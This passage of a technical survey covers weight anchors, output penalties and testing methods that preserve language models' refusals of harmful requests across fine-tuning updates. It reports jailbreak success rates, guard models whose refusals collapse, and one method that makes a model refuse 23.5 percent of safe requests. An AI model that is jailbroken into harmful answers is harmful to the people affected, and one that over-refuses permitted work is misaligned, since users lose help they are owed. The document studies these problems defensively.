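| Llama-2-7B | 50.2 | 14.5 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2 | 17.1 | 19.7 | 10.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8 | 19.2 | 31.9 | 23.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 10.1 |

The weight constraint did better than the activation constraint on all four models. Combining them helped on three, but on Mistral-7B the weight constraint did better alone. These results support using two partial constraints together in many cases, but the experiments did not include an anchor that covers every weight.

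Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence on partial constraints in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*. They froze the weights most relevant to safety in a version of Llama-2-7B and fine-tuned the rest. With no weights frozen, direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around refusals) succeeded 53.8 percent of the time on average. Freezing 10 percent of the weights reduced this to 34.0 percent, and freezing 50 percent reduced it to 18.4 percent. Even with half of the weights fixed at their reference values, training the other half could still change a good deal of behavior.

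Kim and colleagues got better results by rotating each weight matrix into coordinates based on its typical inputs during refusals, then freezing 10 percent of the rotated coefficients. Attacks succeeded 14.7 percent of the time, less often than when half of the original weights were frozen. The advantage was smaller in a separate test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where attacks succeeded 9.2 percent of the time with important original weights frozen and 6.9 percent with rotated coefficients frozen. EWC may have the same weakness as freezing original weights, because it also protects individual weights when the important directions may combine many of them.

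### Behavior on inputs outside the sample

An output penalty directly constrains the behavior a developer cares about, but only on the sampled inputs. Li and Hoiem warned that images for a new task may represent the old task poorly. Preserving outputs on those images still worked well in their experiments, which mostly started from networks trained on large datasets and added smaller tasks. They note that an almost identical method, A-LTM, led its developers to conclude instead that preserving performance requires the old data. The A-LTM experiments started from small datasets and added large ones.

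Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found little benefit from a KL penalty when they fine-tuned three models on four harmless tasks in a row. With the penalty, the average rate of unsafe responses to harmful requests fell only from 36.7 to 33.5 percent on Qwen2.5-7B and from 44.2 to 43.6 percent on LLaMA-3.1-8B, and it rose slightly on Qwen3-4B. The penalty may have been computed only on the tasks' own examples, which would have included few or no harmful requests, or it may have been too weak.

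Penalizing changes to some outputs can increase changes to others. In the earlier linear model, training had to change the output on a medical question by 1. With a strong penalty on changing the general question's output, training makes the narrow change, which has length 1.67 instead of 1. Suppose a third question has a similarity of 0.6 to the medical question and none to the general one. The smallest parameter change would alter its output by 0.6, but the narrow change alters it by 1.67. A test on only the general question would miss this larger change because the output on that question stays the same.

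For language models, a developer can reduce this risk by sampling a wide range of inputs. The inputs need no labels because the original model supplies the answers. Kaczér and colleagues tried a simple form of this by adding harmless prompts with answers written by the original model. With 5 percent extra data, average misalignment on general questions fell from 18.8 to 2.4 percent, and the model still learned the narrow task. The protection does not always need many examples. When a tenth of the data was harmful in Alssum and colleagues' mathematics runs, reducing DER's store from 250 requests to 50 raised the rate of harmful answers only from 2.3 to 3.5 percent.

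### When a weight anchor adds something

A weight anchor can help preserve behavior that the sample misses. In the linear model, the length of the parameter change limits the output change for every question, including the third one, so adding an anchor to the output penalty would reduce the hidden side effect. The anchor would also make the medical change harder to learn. In a deep network, the same limit exists but is much looser.

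An anchor also opposes weight drift that leaves the sampled outputs unchanged. An output penalty does not pull the weights back in those directions, so noise can accumulate there, as it did in Luo and colleagues' unanchored runs. This difference matters mainly in long runs or with an unusually strong anchor.

The experimental evidence for an added benefit is mixed. In Bach and colleagues' sequence of tasks, EWC did much better than the KL penalty on Qwen2.5-7B, reducing unsafe responses from 36.7 to 17.4 percent without lowering average task performance. On LLaMA-3.1-8B it reduced them only from 44.2 to 40.2 percent, and on a second, more varied set of attacks the rate rose from 27.8 to 31.0 percent.

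Comparing two existing methods, SafeInstr and Lisa, comes close to testing replay with and without an anchor. SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data. Lisa alternates between training on safety data and on the new task, with a penalty that limits how far the weights move in each phase. Three studies compared them on Llama-2-7B models fine-tuned on the same collection of school mathematics problems. The table gives the results as percentages, but only comparisons within a row are meaningful because the studies used different test prompts and training settings.

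| Study | Unsafe responses, SafeInstr | Unsafe responses, Lisa | Math solved, SafeInstr | Math solved, Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alssum and colleagues, a tenth of data harmful | 5.8 | 1.8 | 21.4 | 20.0 |
| Kim and colleagues | 13.6 | 10.0 | 38.4 | 14.4 |
| Peng and colleagues | 17.7 | 26.3 | 32.3 | 34.3 |

Lisa was safer in two of the studies, but in one of them it solved far fewer mathematics problems. In the third it was less safe. The methods also differ in how they schedule the safety data, so the anchor may not have caused either result. A cleaner experiment would keep the replayed examples and their schedule fixed, vary the strength of the anchor, and compare models that perform equally well on the task, using prompts unlike any in the replay set.

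## Setting the strength of the anchor and testing a claim of bounded change

A developer has to choose the anchor strength λ by experiment, because neither weight distance nor the value that worked for another model reliably predicts how behavior will change. Suppose an assistant that must keep refusing harmful requests receives monthly updates for a year.

### Saving the reference and writing the tests

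The developer first saves the weights of the approved model. These are the anchor's reference weights, and the saved model's answers are the standard for every later test. Even if the anchor's reference moves during the year, the test standard should stay fixed so that small monthly losses cannot add up unnoticed.

Next, the developer lists the protected behaviors and writes tests for each one. Wiest points out that a penalty can work as designed and still protect the wrong behavior if the developer specified the wrong target. Tests for refusals have to check both whether the model answers harmful requests and whether it refuses safe ones. When Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned a model on code with some harmful data mixed in, the Lisa method limited harmful answers to 1.2 percent, but the model also refused 23.5 percent of safe requests that sounded dangerous.

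The tests also have to count broken output as a failure. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues fine-tuned guard models on harmless general instructions. Guard models screen requests before they reach another model. One of them, Granite Guardian, refused 85 percent of harmful prompts before the fine-tuning and none afterward. It did not comply with any of them either, because all its output was off-topic or incoherent, so a test that counted only harmful answers would have found no failures.

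Measurements inside the network cannot replace these tests. In WildGuard, another guard model, refusals fell from 35 to 5 percent even though, by one measure, its activations separated harmful from harmless prompts slightly better than before.

Some of the tests should use inputs unlike the training data. In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) fine-tuned language models to choose an answer from a list, with a KL penalty to preserve their other outputs. After training on examples of what users want from a service, a 4-billion-parameter model was 7.7 points better at sorting banking questions, and its average on general tests had not changed. But its accuracy on a separate benchmark of 231 decisions fell from 81.4 to 74.9 percent.

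The developer divides the test prompts into a development set for choosing λ and a held-out set for the final claim. If five values of λ all give a true failure rate of 0.1 percent, and the developer tests each on 3,000 prompts, each value has a 5 percent chance of showing no failures. If the results are independent, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one value shows none, and the developer would naturally pick that one.

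Two recent papers show how to avoid this. *STORM* (2026) uses an L2-SP penalty to fine-tune a model that predicts how strongly a compound binds to a protein. The paper reports choosing λ and the number of training steps together on validation data, then retraining from the pretrained weights with those settings and evaluating once on held-out data. Wiest chose λ the same way from a fixed grid of five values, and decided before the final test that a difference of less than one percentage point would not matter in practice.

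### Sweeping the strength

The sweep should cover several orders of magnitude and include λ = 0, since only an unanchored run shows what the anchor contributes. For a pull applied separately from the optimizer's step, the learning rates suggest where to start. A displacement present at the beginning of the run shrinks by a factor of about

e^(−λS)

where S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. With 3,000 steps at a constant rate of 0.0001, S is 0.3. The pull then removes 3 percent of an early displacement at λ = 0.1, 26 percent at λ = 1 and 95 percent at λ = 10. A sweep over 0, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 would therefore run from no pull to one that dominates.

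If the learning rate changes during the run, the developer needs the whole sum. *Straight to Zero* (2025), which studies weight decay in language model training, shows that the value of ηλ at a single step does not determine how much influence earlier updates still have. A cosine schedule that falls to zero has an average rate of about half its peak, so it roughly halves S compared with a constant rate at that peak.

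Learning rates give no such guidance for EWC, because the importance values also scale the pull. The strengths that recent papers settled on differ by a factor of 100 million:

- *Elastic Weight Consolidation for Knowledge Graph Continual Learning* (2025) reports the least forgetting at λ = 10 when each task covered certain types of relation, and at 0.1 when each task held a random mix of facts.
- *Navigating the Reality Gap* (2025), on speech recognition for medical phone calls, reports the best balance at 10.
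- *From Weights to Features* (2026) selected 100 for a language model.
- *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* reports the highest accuracy for its corrected version of EWC at 10,000 to 20,000.
- *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) used 10 million for EWC with LoRA.

The knowledge graph experiments tried only strengths of 0.1, 1 and 10, and both of their best values were at the edge of that range. A developer who gets such a result should extend the sweep until the results get worse on both sides of the best value. Uniform penalties need a sweep too, since *Gradient-based Fine-Tuning through Pre-trained Model Regularization* (2025) tested strengths from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³ for a pull toward pretrained weights and found a different best value for each image dataset. The pull at a given λ also depends on the formula. *STORM* omits the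 factor of ½ from the penalty, so its λ pulls twice as hard as the same value in the L2-SP formula given earlier.

At each strength, the developer records the task score, the distance from the reference weights, the results on protected behaviors and the results on inputs unlike the training data. The developer then chooses the strength with the best task score among those that pass every test of protected behavior. If none passes, the anchor is not enough by itself, and the developer can add a penalty on outputs or change the training data. The distance helps explain the results, but the developer does not use it to choose the strength.

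After every update, the developer repeats the tests against the original model, because a setting that worked on earlier updates can fail on the next. Su and Zhang designed a screening rule to decide for each starting model whether their simplified bound on forgetting was safe to use. The rule removed every failure in the earlier data, but on new starting models there were violations in 5 of 31 conditions, more than the 4 their criterion allowed.

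Developers also need a new sweep when the run length changes. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) recommends tuning the learning rate and weight decay together for every run length, if the developer has the resources. That advice is about decay toward zero, but a separate pull toward reference weights depends on ηλ in the same way.

### Strengths that adapt during training

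Some recent methods adjust the pull while the model trains. *SAMBAR* (Shrivastava, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies a force with two parts to the weights of a robot-control model. One part is the usual penalty gradient, proportional to the weights' current displacement from their target. The other adds up the displacement over all past steps, so it keeps growing as long as the weights stay away from the target. Control engineers call this integral action and use it to remove the lasting offset that a proportional force leaves.

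If the target is the old weights, the force keeps growing until the weights return to them, and then the model has learned nothing. SAMBAR therefore gives each weight a target between its old and current values. The target is close to the old value for weights that matter mostly to old tasks, and close to the current value for weights that matter mostly to the new task.

The table shows the success rates, in percent, of a model trained on 32 simulated tasks after it also learned to put a pot on a stove. Before learning the new task, it succeeded 93.9 percent of the time on the old tasks and 6 percent of the time on the new one.

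| Method | Old tasks | New task |
|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 56.1 | 96 |
| Fixed uniform pull | 71.5 | 74 |
| Growing uniform pull | 91.8 | 4 |
| EWC | 47.1 | 96 |
| SAMBAR | 89.7 | 86 |

SAMBAR clearly had the best balance, though it trained for twice as many steps as the other methods. The comparison with EWC is less informative because Shrivastava and colleagues set every penalty strength to 0.02, which is below all the EWC values listed above. At that strength, EWC preserved less than training without any anchor. A sweep might have found a much better setting. *From Weights to Features* compares methods more fairly by rescaling other methods' importance values to match the average size of EWC's before using the same λ.

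Hossain and colleagues adapt λ, the strength of a penalty on activations. Every 20 steps, they compare the gradients of the task loss and the safety penalty, then raise λ if the two conflict and lower it if they agree. The method brought Granite Guardian's refusal rate back to 75 percent, but the adaptation can have contributed little, because smoothing limits each increase in λ to 2.5 percent. With 2,000 examples, three passes and 32 examples per weight update, a run has about 190 updates. If the 20 steps are weight updates, λ could have risen only from 0.1 to about 0.125. A developer who uses an adaptive rule also has to check that the rule can adjust λ quickly enough for the length of the run.

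### Signs that the anchor has failed

A stable weight distance can be misleading, because behavior may have changed long before the distance leveled off, as it did in the experiments by Luo and colleagues. The developer can check for this by saving checkpoints early in the run, for example after 1 and 10 percent of the steps, and running the same behavioral tests on them as on the final model. If behavior has already changed by the first checkpoint, a stable distance later does not show that the anchor preserved the original behavior.

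The run may also be much shorter than the time constant 1/(ηλ), in which case the anchor barely pulls on the weights. If the anchored and unanchored runs look alike, or λS is far below 1, the developer cannot credit the anchor with preserving anything.

If the anchor is too strong, the model barely learns. In *Navigating the Reality Gap*, an EWC strength of 1,000 or more effectively froze the LoRA weights. *From Weights to Features* describes a model that kept almost everything at λ = 10,000 but learned little. In such a run, the training loss hardly falls and the distance stays near zero, so the model passes all the protected tests, and the developer has to check the task score as well. An anchor that is too weak does not necessarily help the new task either. The model in *From Weights to Features* forgot more at λ = 10 than at λ = 100 and did not learn new tasks any better.

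Average scores can hide changes in individual answers. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) separately counts the questions that a model answered correctly before training but incorrectly afterward, and those that changed the other way. For example, a model could score 800 out of 1,000 on four-option questions both before and after an update, even though 60 answers went from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right.

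Lucky guesses account for some of these changes. Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of how many, about 13 in this example. Their formula assumes that the questions a model must guess on after training are unrelated to those it guessed on before. If they are the same questions and the model guesses afresh each time, guessing alone would turn about 50 right answers into wrong ones. A developer can measure the effect of guessing directly by running the reference model twice, with the answer options in a different order, and counting the answers that change.

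Li and Wagle compare models with an exact sign test on the questions where their predictions differ. The test checks whether one model wins more of these questions than chance would explain. It would find no significant difference in the example with 60 changes each way, so a developer who has promised to preserve particular answers should also report the number of changes in each direction.

### How many tests a claim needs

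Suppose the developer draws 3,000 harmful requests at random from those the approved model refuses, and the updated model refuses them all. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 3,000, the limit is 0.0998 percent. A higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time.

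After 12 updates, the developer has 12 such statements, each with up to a 5 percent risk of being wrong. The risk that at least one is wrong could be as high as 60 percent. To keep the total at 5 percent, the developer divides it by 12, allowing each statement a risk of about 0.42 percent:

p = 1 − (0.05/12)^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.18 percent

This correction works even if errors in different months are related. Su and Zhang used the same correction when they tested their bounds on 64 facts at once.

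The table gives the upper limits when no test fails.

| Tests per update | Limit for one update | Limit for all 12 updates jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 24.0% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.18% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.018% |

The developer would need about 5,500 tests per update to keep the joint limit at 0.1 percent. One failure in 3,000 tests raises the limit for a single update from 0.10 to 0.16 percent.

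Small test sets leave much uncertainty. Hossain and colleagues measured refusals on 20 harmful prompts, so Granite Guardian's recovery to 75 percent means 15 refusals, with a 95 percent interval of 51 to 91 percent. The collapse to zero is clear, but 20 prompts are too few to tell whether the repaired model is worse than the original, which refused 17.

The calculation assumes that the developer drew the prompts independently and at random from the population that the claim describes. Prompts that employees wrote or chose because they seemed important are useful tests, but they do not support a claim about the failure rate on real users' requests.

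Similar prompts also weaken the result. If the 3,000 prompts are 30 rewordings each of 100 requests, and all rewordings of a request succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 100 tests and the limit rises to 3 percent. The correct limit is probably between 0.1 and 3 percent, since Li, Dai and colleagues found that even a few random extra tokens can change how harmful an answer is.

If earlier test results influenced how the developer trained an update, that update needs new prompts, because reusing the old ones may let the developer gradually fit the model to the test set. If the classifier that checks the answers misses half of all failures, the limit doubles.

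Finally, the limit applies only to random requests. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, someone who sends 1,000 of them has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer requests.

### Wording the claims

Su and Zhang warn that people may quote a bound on forgetting in cases where its assumptions do not hold. Making separate claims about distance, tested behavior and untested behavior reduces this risk.

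To make a claim about distance, the developer could write, "After each of the 12 updates, the anchored weights differed from the reference weights by at most 0.5 percent of the reference vector's length." The developer can support this by calculating the distance directly from the saved weights and listing any weights that the anchor left out. With LoRA, the calculation has to use the product of the two trained matrices, not the size of each one. A promise about future updates needs further support, such as projecting the weights to within a fixed distance of the reference, or a bound whose conditions the developer checks during every run.

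A claim about tested behavior could read: "For harmful requests from collection C that the approved model refuses, each updated model's failure rate was below 0.18 percent, with 95 percent joint confidence for all 12 updates." To support it, the developer would need to test each update on 3,000 random requests of this kind, none of them used to choose λ, and find no failures under a definition fixed in advance. The developer should also publish how the model generated its answers and how often the judge misses a failure. To credit the anchor for the result, the developer would also need an unanchored run that did worse on the same tests.

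For everything else, the developer can accurately write, "We have not established a limit on how much the updates changed other behavior. Tests of mathematics, translation and medical advice found no drop of more than one percentage point." To support the second sentence, the developer needs results for each subject, with enough questions to detect a drop of that size. To replace the first sentence with a numerical limit, the developer would need either a random sample from the wider range of requests or a proof that covers those requests and every weight setting within the allowed distance.
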